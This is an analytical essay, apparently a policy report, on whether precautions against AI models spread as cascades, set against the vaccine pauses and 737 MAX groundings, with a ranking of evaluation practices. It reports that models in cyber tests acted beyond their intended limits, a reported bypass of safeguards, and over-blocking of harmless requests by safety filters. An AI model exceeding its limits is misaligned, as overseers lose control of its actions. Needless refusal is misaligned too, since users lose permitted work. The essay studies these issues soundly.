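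The requirement that the harm be unproved does exclude some cases, though one could also object that no future harm is ever proved. If a manufacturer finds glass in its jars of baby food and one shop after another removes them, the later shops may be copying the first, but the danger is not in doubt. We also need to specify what remains unproved. In April 2026, Anthropic had good evidence that Claude Mythos Preview could attack software, but it did not have good evidence of how much damage a public release would cause.

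The condition about reasons is the hardest to check, because stated reasons can mislead. Checking it means comparing them with behaviour, such as whether an organisation that had the same evidence as others carried on until they stopped. The condition doesn't treat following others as a fault, because another actor's decision can be good evidence, especially if that actor knows more.

That creates a problem for the condition about new evidence, because if an earlier decision is itself evidence, every new decision adds some. The definition therefore counts only evidence about the harm, such as test results or accident reports. The word "little" is still vague. A reasonable test is whether the new evidence would have persuaded an actor that had carried on until then to change course, even if nobody else had acted. The answer will often be a matter of degree, and a series of decisions can be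 a cascade at some points and not at others.

### The vaccine pauses of March 2021

On 7 March 2021 Austria stopped using one batch of AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine after a recipient died with blood clots and another fell ill. Denmark, Norway and Iceland suspended the whole vaccine on 11 March. By 16 March, 17 EU states had fully or partly paused its use.

At first the evidence was very weak. The European Medicines Agency, the EU's drug regulator, knew of 30 clotting events among about 5 million people who had received the vaccine. Clots are common enough that this total did not by itself suggest the vaccine was causing them. If one person in 1,000 develops a clot each year, a group of 5 million will have about 96 cases in a single week, although doctors do not report every case.

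Germany had better evidence when it paused on 15 March. Its vaccine regulator had found seven cases of a rare clot in the veins that drain the brain among 1.6 million vaccinated people, where it would have expected about one. France, Italy and Spain announced pauses the same day. Italy's medicines agency said its decision was in line with those of other European countries. The agency's director, Nicola Magrini, told a newspaper that the choice was political and that Italy had stopped because several countries, including Germany and France, had done so.

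The pauses therefore meet the definition in part. The countries acted in a visible sequence on an unproved harm, and Italy publicly cited other countries' decisions as a reason. Little new evidence emerged between Denmark's pause and those that followed over the next three days. But Germany's rare cases were new and important, so its pause was much less like copying. The countries that stopped later that day could have been responding to Germany's evidence, its decision or both.

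On 18 March the European regulator concluded that the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks and that it did not raise the overall risk of clots, but the regulator could not rule out a link to the rare clots. Most countries resumed vaccination within days. On 7 April the regulator confirmed a probable link and listed the condition, a combination of unusual clots and low blood platelets, as a very rare side effect. By then it had reports of 18 deaths among about 25 million recipients, fewer than one in a million, though the risk appeared higher for younger people.

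The vaccine did have a dangerous side effect, but this does not show that pausing it for everyone was right. Suppose a pause delays a million vaccinations by a week and the vaccine prevents 80% of Covid-19 deaths. If the people waiting are in their seventies and each has a 1 in 20,000 chance of dying of Covid-19 that week without the vaccine, the delay leads to about 40 deaths, whereas the vaccine would have killed about one person. If they are in their twenties and the weekly risk is 1 in 5 million, the delay leads to about 0.16 deaths, so waiting could be sensible. These Covid-19 risks are invented, but they illustrate why many countries' later decision to give this vaccine only to older people was more proportionate than a general pause.

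The pause could also cause harm after it ended, because a regulator can lift a precaution more quickly than it can convince people that the precaution was unnecessary. Polls taken within days found that trust in the vaccine had fallen in Germany, France, Italy and Spain.

### The groundings of the Boeing 737 MAX

On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. Less than five months earlier, a Lion Air plane of the same new model had crashed soon after take-off, killing 189. China grounded the model on 11 March, citing the similarities between the two crashes. Singapore, Australia, Britain and the European Union acted on 12 March. Britain's regulator said it did not have enough information from the flight recorder and was acting as a precaution.

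The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) said that day it had found no basis for grounding the plane. But it grounded the plane on 13 March, a few hours after Canada did, citing evidence from the crash site and new satellite data showing that the two flights had behaved alike.

Investigators later found that in both crashes, a faulty sensor had caused software to push the plane's nose down repeatedly. The flaw was in the design, so other planes were at risk too. After the first crash, the FAA's own analysts had estimated that without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The plane did not return to service in the United States until the end of 2020.

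The regulators acted publicly, one after another, on a danger that nobody had yet proved, and most acted before the satellite data became available. How much they influenced one another is less clear. Each knew that two planes of the same new model had crashed within five months, which was already strong evidence of danger. Modern jets have roughly one fatal crash in 3 million flights, and the MAX had made around half a million, so the chance of two or more crashes by bad luck alone was about 1%. Some regulators would probably have grounded the plane even if China had not. But dozens of countries acted within about two days, and as more did so, it became harder for the rest to explain why they were waiting.

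If this was a cascade, following was the right decision. The first regulators to ground the plane had much better evidence than the first countries to pause the vaccine. Grounding was also less dangerous than the pause, because passengers could take other planes, whereas many Europeans had no other vaccine available that week. A regulator that copied its neighbours would have done well in 2019 and badly in 2021, so the number of regulators that have adopted a precaution is a poor guide to whether the next one should.

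### Applying the definition to AI

The table applies the four conditions to these two cases and to the AI episodes.

| Case | Visible sequence | Unproved serious harm | Earlier precautions among the reasons | Little new evidence in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine pauses, 2021 | Yes | Yes | Yes for Italy, unclear for others | Yes at first, no for Germany |
| 737 MAX groundings, 2019 | Yes | Yes | Likely for some regulators | Mostly, until 13 March |
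| Companies' biology safeguards, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Possible, but not shown | No |
| Companies' cyber restrictions, April 2026 | Yes | Partly | Perhaps for the timing | No |
| US directive to Anthropic, June 2026 | Yes | Yes | Probably | Mostly |

In 2025 OpenAI and Google each tested a new model before restricting it, so each company had new evidence for its decision. Anthropic's example may have influenced them, but there is no sign that either company would otherwise have released its model without extra safeguards.

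The companies' cyber restrictions in April 2026 fit the definition even less well, because Anthropic had demonstrated its model's ability and OpenAI was extending a programme it had already started.

The government's June directive fits the term best. Amazon's report of a small gap in the safeguards was new evidence, but it probably would not have led to a suspension if Anthropic had never treated such models as too dangerous to release. Even so, the caution spread only one step, from one company to one government. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol two weeks later, but it did so at the government's request, so this does not lengthen the cascade.

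The June directive also resembles an availability cascade in some ways. Kuran and Sunstein call people who publicise a danger to advance an agenda, whether selfish or altruistic, "availability entrepreneurs". David Sacks, the presidential adviser who complained that Anthropic had worried everyone, in effect accused the company of this. But Anthropic had much better evidence than the campaigners against Alar, and officials could examine some of it. The officials may also have feared blame for an attack they had been warned about, though nothing they published shows that this affected their decision.

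### When is a cascade a mistake?

Precautions can be right or wrong whether or not they belong to a cascade. OpenAI was not following anyone when it restricted Astra, and later tests confirmed the danger. Google also relied on its own tests when it raised its alert about Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, but later decided that the model had not reached the threshold. The groundings and the vaccine pauses, which may have been cascades, also include at least one good and one bad outcome.

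Munthe has argued that people should judge a risky decision by whether it was responsible given what the decision-maker knew, or could have found out, at the time, so a bad outcome does not prove that the decision was wrong. By that standard, Google's alert was reasonable even if the model was harmless, because Google's experts had reported that the model gave substantial help with parts of an attack, and the model stayed on sale with safeguards. The first general vaccine pauses are harder to defend, because officials could already see that clots were no more common than usual and that delaying vaccination would lead to deaths.

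A cascade does make some mistakes more likely. Followers may overestimate the evidence because they count each earlier precaution as a separate confirmation. They may also adopt a precaution that suited the first actor but does not suit them. Norway had few Covid-19 deaths in March 2021, so it could wait for more information about the vaccine without risking many lives. Waiting was much more dangerous in Italy, where hundreds of people were dying each day.

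Steel's two tests are more useful than the label "cascade" for judging the June directive. A rule against anything that might lead to serious cyberattacks would have counted against the directive too, because it took Mythos 5 away from people who were using it to protect important systems. Anthropic could also have taken a less disruptive precaution by training a new filter against the technique in Amazon's report, as it later did, while its vetted users kept their access.

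Uncertainty about how far the bypass went could justify suspending Fable 5 for a few days. It is a much weaker reason to keep the model unavailable until the end of the month, after Anthropic had shown that older models could find the same flaws.

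## Which evaluation practices keep caution in line with the evidence?

The most useful practices improve the evidence about a model or help other people check that evidence. They can expose false alarms and reveal dangers that earlier tests missed. Practices that only shorten or narrow a restriction are riskier because they can weaken a justified one. The table ranks nine practices by how well they reduce false alarms without letting real dangers through. The order is a judgement, and practices in neighbouring rows differ little on this measure.

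| Rank | Practice | Effect on false alarms | Risk of missing a real danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Publish the test results | Large, because others can check the verdict | Low, if hazardous details stay confidential |
| 2 | Compare the model with people | Large where tests exaggerate real-world help | Low, if the study is big enough |
| 3 | Use different tests | Large where existing tests share a flaw | Falls, because a new test may find what others missed |
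| 4 | Say whether the capability was shown, ruled out or left open | Moderate | Low |
| 5 | Have evaluators reach verdicts separately | Moderate where judgement matters | Low |
| 6 | Set a review date and a condition for lifting | Makes false alarms shorter, not rarer | Moderate if the restriction lapses automatically |
| 7 | Fix thresholds before testing | Moderate | Moderate, because thresholds go out of date |
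| 8 | Limit the restriction to the model and use tested | Moderate | Moderate, because similar models may escape |
| 9 | Measure the cost to legitimate users | Small | High if nobody measures the benefits too |

### Publishing the results

When a developer announces a restriction without its test results, rivals have to guess what it found. In the worked example with five companies, pooling the results cut false alarms from 24% to 6% and caught almost as many dangerous models.

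In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed 28 requirements for reporting tests of chemical and biological capability, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. A developer must state which threat each test concerns, how many questions it contains, who or what graded the answers, and which version of the model took it. It must also report scores with margins of error and describe how it elicited the model's capabilities. Finally, it must explain how the results led to its conclusion, how much time staff had to consider them before release, and whether anyone disagreed. The standard covers only reporting, so a developer could meet every requirement with a poor test if readers could see why it was poor.

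Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three predate the standard, so the results show where companies started, not how they responded to it. Of the 23 requirements, 16 were at least partly met by one or more reports, including eight that were fully met, and no report met the other seven. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of the 20 requirements that applied to one test, but only 8 of 22 for another. The best results for any single test were 11 of 23 in Anthropic's report and 5 of 19 in Google's. These were among the most detailed reports available at the time, so other developers were probably doing worse.

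Better reporting can increase caution as well as reduce it. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on SecureBio's virology questions, which suggests that o3 was no more dangerous than o1. But OpenAI used an easier version of the test, in which the model picks a single correct answer. When SecureBio tested both models on the harder version, which requires every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI disclosed the format but didn't mention that it might hide an improvement.

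The strongest objection to publishing is that the details could help an attacker. STREAM lets developers leave out hazardous information if they show it to an independent body, such as a government institute, which then vouches for it in the report. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends openness by default, with enough detail for others to judge a test and, where feasible, repeat it. It still recommends withholding weapons-related and cyber datasets and methods for defeating safeguards, according to AISI.

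Confidential sharing is only a partial answer, because rivals still have to trust the body that saw the evidence. They cannot reanalyse the evidence themselves or notice a mistake that the body missed. But companies could publish much of what the 2025 reports left out, such as human experts' scores and margins of error, without helping anyone build a weapon.

### Saying what the tests settled

People who know nothing else about a model can take a restriction on it as proof that it is dangerous. To prevent this, a developer can state whether its tests showed the dangerous capability, ruled it out or left the question open, as OpenAI did in both of its announcements about Astra.

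STREAM applies the same idea to individual tests by requiring developers to say which scores would be strong evidence that a capability is present or that it is absent. In one of the standard's invented examples, a score below 60% on a multiple-choice test rules out expert-level laboratory troubleshooting, because the real work is much harder than the test. A higher score is only minor evidence of danger and means that the developer should test further, so a rival that knew this would not mistake a score of 65% for proof.

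The verdict would be even more useful with a confidence level. Suppose a developer announces a 15% chance that its model exceeds a threshold. A rival with a similar model should probably restrict it too if its policy is to do so at a 10% chance, but not if its policy is to wait for 25%. Without the number, the rival would know only that the developer was worried. Publishing the number would also let others check over time whether the developer tends to be too worried or not worried enough. Such numbers could be falsely precise, and experts did badly at predicting the results of the laboratory trial with novices, but a developer that restricts a model has already made a rough estimate of the danger.

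Readers also need to know how much risk the developer will accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining the risk it would tolerate, often because its policy used words like "severe" and "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

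### Comparing the model with people

A test score is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. In its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, they found that Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and roughly matched them on the others. The virology comparison favored the model because the experts had taken a harder version of the test. Even so, the human scores made the results look more worrying than Google's chart did.

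A poor comparison can also cause a false alarm. If the experts are rushed, badly paid or unable to use their normal tools, they will do worse than they could, and the model will look more capable than it is. McCaslin and colleagues therefore require developers to report how many people took the test, their qualifications, how the developer recruited them, and how much time and help they had. They also warn against relying on comparisons with other AI models. If each new model is only slightly better than the last, a developer can keep concluding that little has changed while the danger keeps rising.

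The best comparison is a controlled trial. The biology trials justify the second place in the table, because they showed how much written questions had overstated the help novices would get in a laboratory. Trials have to be very large when success is rare. If 5% of people succeed without a model, researchers need about 435 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that the model doubles the success rate. The laboratory trial had 153 people in total.

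Standards are weakest for evidence from trials with people. STREAM's 28 requirements cover sets of test questions, and it offers only preliminary advice on these trials. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, omits them entirely. The network is a group of government evaluators that includes the US, the UK and the EU. Its guidance also omits how to interpret results, although developers decide at that stage whether an inconclusive test justifies a restriction.

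### Different tests and separate verdicts

If five companies use the same flawed test, their five warnings may all come from one mistake. Varying the questions helps because an oddity in a few of them affects the result less. Adding a second test that works differently helps more. For example, a company could keep the common virology questions, so that people can compare its model with others, and add a practical task without the same weaknesses.

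Graders can introduce a shared error too. Developers often have an AI model mark long answers. McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that AI graders recognise models from their own family and mark them more generously. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to check automated marks against human judgements on a representative sample.

Developers may also have trained a model on the test questions, in which case a high score could reflect memory. SecureBio keeps some of its tasks entirely private and regularly compares models' scores on them with their scores on the rest. When it runs its other private tests for a developer, it reports only overall scores and does not share the answers. These precautions matter particularly for SecureBio because several leading companies have used its virology questions.

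Evaluators who use different tests may still influence one another when they interpret the results. An outside expert who knows that the developer has already restricted a model may give an ambiguous result more weight than it deserves. To prevent this, each evaluator can write down a verdict and a confidence level before seeing anyone else's, and then they can compare them.

When Reed and colleagues graded the companies' reports, two of them separately scored most of the tests and recorded their reasons. All three then discussed the differences and used a majority vote to settle the few that remained. STREAM does not require evaluators to reach their verdicts separately, and there is little direct evidence of how much doing so would help in AI testing. It probably matters most in biology, where experts have to judge how useful an answer would be to an attacker, and less on a cyber range,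 where a model either reaches its target or does not.

### What makes an evaluator independent?

Outside evaluators add little if the developer controls what they can see and say. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organisations, has a standard called AEF-1 that sets conditions for their work. SecureBio, which helped to write it, describes how it complies:

- **Access:** It asks for models without safety filters or safety training, and says publicly if its access was insufficient.
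- **Money:** It discloses any funding for an assessment and never accepts funding that depends on the result.
- **Control:** It chooses the methods and writes its own conclusions.
- **Redaction:** Developers may identify confidential business information before publication, but they cannot remove results because they are unfavourable.

SecureBio also promises to say whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions. Such a statement would have been useful in METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic. However, the description of how SecureBio meets these conditions comes from SecureBio itself.

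Developers have also published advice. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recognises in its *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) that outsiders can confirm safety claims and contribute independent methods and expertise, but it recommends their assessments only "where appropriate". OpenAI published *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* in May 2026. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says assessments should disclose the system tested, its tools, the elicitation methods, the resources available and the checks on the results. This list largely overlaps with STREAM's, so companies and outside researchers now agree on much of what a good report contains.

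Funding for evaluators is harder to agree on. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* calls charitable funding unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that the leading companies pay into a common fund. An evaluator could then offend one company without losing all its income, though it would still depend on the industry.

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports on its models' dangers every three to six months and has outsiders review them. Reviewers must be experts in testing for dangerous capabilities, and neither they nor their organisation may have a financial interest in the company. They should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for revenue. The Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice of reviewers. Reviewers receive the report with only the redactions that the law or Anthropic's legal rights require, and the company asks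 them to publish their comments within 30 days. They assess the evidence, the reasoning and the redactions in the public version, and they may criticise Anthropic as long as they protect confidential information.

These rules would make a review credible, but Anthropic seldom has to hold one. A review is compulsory only if the report covers a model that meets the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits information important for judging the risk. The trust can also request one. A cautious finding about biological weapons or cyberattacks does not trigger a review by itself, however heavily Anthropic redacts the evidence. Reviewers cannot block a decision. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally approve the report before the reviewers finish, although Anthropic hopes to complete reviews earlier in future.

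*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the written commitments of 12 companies. Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Seven companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could improve a great deal by copying one another. A company's actual behaviour may be better or worse than its written commitments.

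After a cautious finding, outsiders can test the model while safeguards protect the public, because the developer has already restricted it. AISI's tests of Astra, for example, were still useful three months after OpenAI's verdict. This partly answers the common objection that independent testing takes longer than release schedules allow. Developers have sometimes given their safety teams only days to test a new model, and a 30-day review would not fit into such a schedule. The delay is a greater problem when a developer wants to release a model without restrictions, because a missed danger could do harm before the review ends.

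Outside testing can itself be dangerous. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two of its external testers had identified incidents in which models acted beyond the intended limits of cyber tests. Such tests sometimes lower a model's safeguards to measure its underlying ability. Each additional evaluator is therefore another place where a capable model may run with weak protections, which is a good reason to prefer a few well-secured evaluators to many.

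### Fixing thresholds before testing

A developer that interprets its results only after seeing them can raise or lower its threshold for concern to suit the circumstances. It might decide that an alarming score is acceptable because a launch is due, or that a mediocre score is alarming because a rival has just restricted a model. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to say what evidence would have changed their conclusion, and whether they registered this beforehand with a credible outsider.

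In one invented example, a company raises its risk rating if at least three of five conditions hold. The conditions include beating the average human expert on two or more tests and raising novices' success by at least 30 percentage points. The company tells the UK and US government institutes about the rule before testing begins. Such a rule prevents a single odd result from deciding the rating.

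None of the three reports from spring 2025 specified what would have changed its conclusion. Anthropic came closest by publishing thresholds for individual tests, but it did not explain how it would combine them. It was already running 23 private hacking challenges and simulated attacks on networks of 25 to 50 machines, but it had no formal threshold for cyberattack at any safety level, as Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) recorded that November. Anthropic's July 2026 policy still does not set one.

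Developers have a serious objection to fixed thresholds. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance because it thought predefined tests could miss new risks or be stricter than the danger justified, and because its most accurate tests changed too often. Karnofsky later complained in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work. Keeping tests current has since become harder. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a Stanford report's warning that tests meant to stay difficult for years "are saturated in months".

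Reed and colleagues sensibly reply that developers should publish thresholds as a guide instead of a binding rule. A developer could then change its mind if the test turned out to be too easy, but it would have to say so. Outsiders could tell a new interpretation from new evidence, which was difficult when Google changed its biological threshold in 2025. A guide protects less against bias than a binding rule would, so fixed thresholds rank below practices that improve the evidence itself.

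### Why tests tend to underestimate models

Tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do, and users often discover new abilities after release. STREAM therefore asks developers to predict how much a model will improve over the next three to six months as people find better ways to use it.

When tests underestimate capabilities, reassuring results are weaker evidence than they look. Suppose a test catches 60% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, and a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous before testing. An alarm raises that chance to 75%, while a clear result lowers it only to 9.5%. If the test caught only half of dangerous models, the chance after a clear result would be 11.6%. A company that restricts models with more than a 10% chance of being dangerous would then be right to restrict this one, even though the test had found nothing.

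A second, independent test with the same 60% detection rate would reduce the chance of danger from 9.5% to 4.2% if it also found nothing. Repeating the original test unchanged would hardly lower the figure, because anything that hid the ability the first time would probably hide it again. Results from different tests can therefore justify lifting a restriction as well as imposing one.

Underestimation is also a reason to be careful about requiring more proof before a developer acts. If a company had to wait for an outside verdict, a controlled trial and a published report before restricting a model, it would have fewer false alarms but would leave some dangerous models unprotected for months. It is safer to let a developer restrict its own model quickly on weak evidence, and to expect stronger evidence before other companies copy the restriction or a government makes it compulsory.

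Tests can also overestimate what a model can do. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that testers may tune their methods so closely to a particular test that the model looks more capable than it is. More importantly, the test may be much easier than causing the harm it stands for, as the virology questions were. More elicitation corrects only underestimates, so researchers have to use more realistic tasks to correct overestimates.

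### Ending a restriction

Temporary precautions can easily become permanent because nobody has to decide to keep them. Setting a review date forces that decision, and stating the condition for lifting a precaution makes clear what evidence would end it.

Some of the restrictions in 2025 and 2026 lacked either a published condition for lifting them or a date for reconsidering them. The US government never published what Anthropic needed to show to have the June directive lifted, and Anthropic set no date for reconsidering the protections on Claude Opus 4.

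Anthropic can now review its safeguards in its regular Risk Reports, each of which must describe the current evidence and any noteworthy changes in safeguards since the last report. But the company's policy contains no condition for lifting safeguards, and for known biological and chemical weapons Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve" them. This is reasonable for its best models, since each new one is likely to be more capable and the doubt will probably grow. It makes less sense for small or old models that later tests may show to be harmless.

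Reviews can also come too often. Until October 2024, Anthropic's policy called for a full round of tests every three months. The company changed this to six months, or sooner if a model improved enough, because the shorter interval left its staff too little time to develop better tests. A sensible schedule would depend on how long new evidence takes to gather. Checking whether a model can attack real software may take only a few weeks, while a laboratory trial takes most of a year to plan, run and analyse.

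If the date passes and the evidence is still unclear, the safer default is for a developer to continue its own restriction and publish the reason. The developer is losing business, so it already has a motive to complete the tests. A government order should more often expire unless officials renew it with reasons, because they do not bear the losses it causes and may fear blame if they lift it. But the order should continue if the company refuses access, because otherwise the company could just wait for it to expire.

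### Narrow restrictions and their costs

A finding about one model can spread to others that nobody has tested. Developers have often avoided this, as Anthropic did when it released Claude Sonnet 4 without the protections it gave Opus 4. The US government's June directive, by contrast, covered Mythos 5 as well as the model in Amazon's report.

People can keep a restriction narrow only if they know exactly which model the developer tested. STREAM requires the developer to say whether it tested the released version and, if not, to estimate how the two versions differ. The difference can be surprising, because models with safety training have sometimes scored higher on dangerous-capability tests than versions without it.

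If a company restricts only the model it tested, it may leave an equally capable one unprotected, and customers may move to that model. A developer should therefore extend a restriction to closely related models until it has tested them, but it does not need to include much weaker models or unrelated uses. Filters for biological weapons, for example, should not block ordinary programming.

Filters often block more legitimate requests than one would expect from their accuracy. If 100 out of 10 million requests are attempts to cause serious harm, a filter that catches 99% of them and wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless requests will stop 99 harmful requests and about 50,000 harmless ones. Those errors may still be justified if one of the 99 could have led to a catastrophe. But a company that copies the filter for a model without the dangerous ability will block just as many harmless requests for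 almost no benefit.

Developers already publish some information about how their safeguards hinder legitimate users. Anthropic, for example, has admitted that its newer classifier interrupts harmless coding more often. Its policy also requires each Risk Report to explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, but not to measure how much the safeguards hinder users. STREAM does not cover these effects either. Useful figures would include the share of blocked requests that were harmless, the time users spent appealing, and the number of qualified people the company refused access.

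Measuring the downsides of caution ranks last because it doesn't show whether a model is dangerous. It can also bias decisions towards loosening safeguards, because companies can count customer complaints but not the attacks that safeguards prevented. They could partly correct this bias by having staff review a random sample of blocked requests and publishing how many looked like real attempts at misuse.
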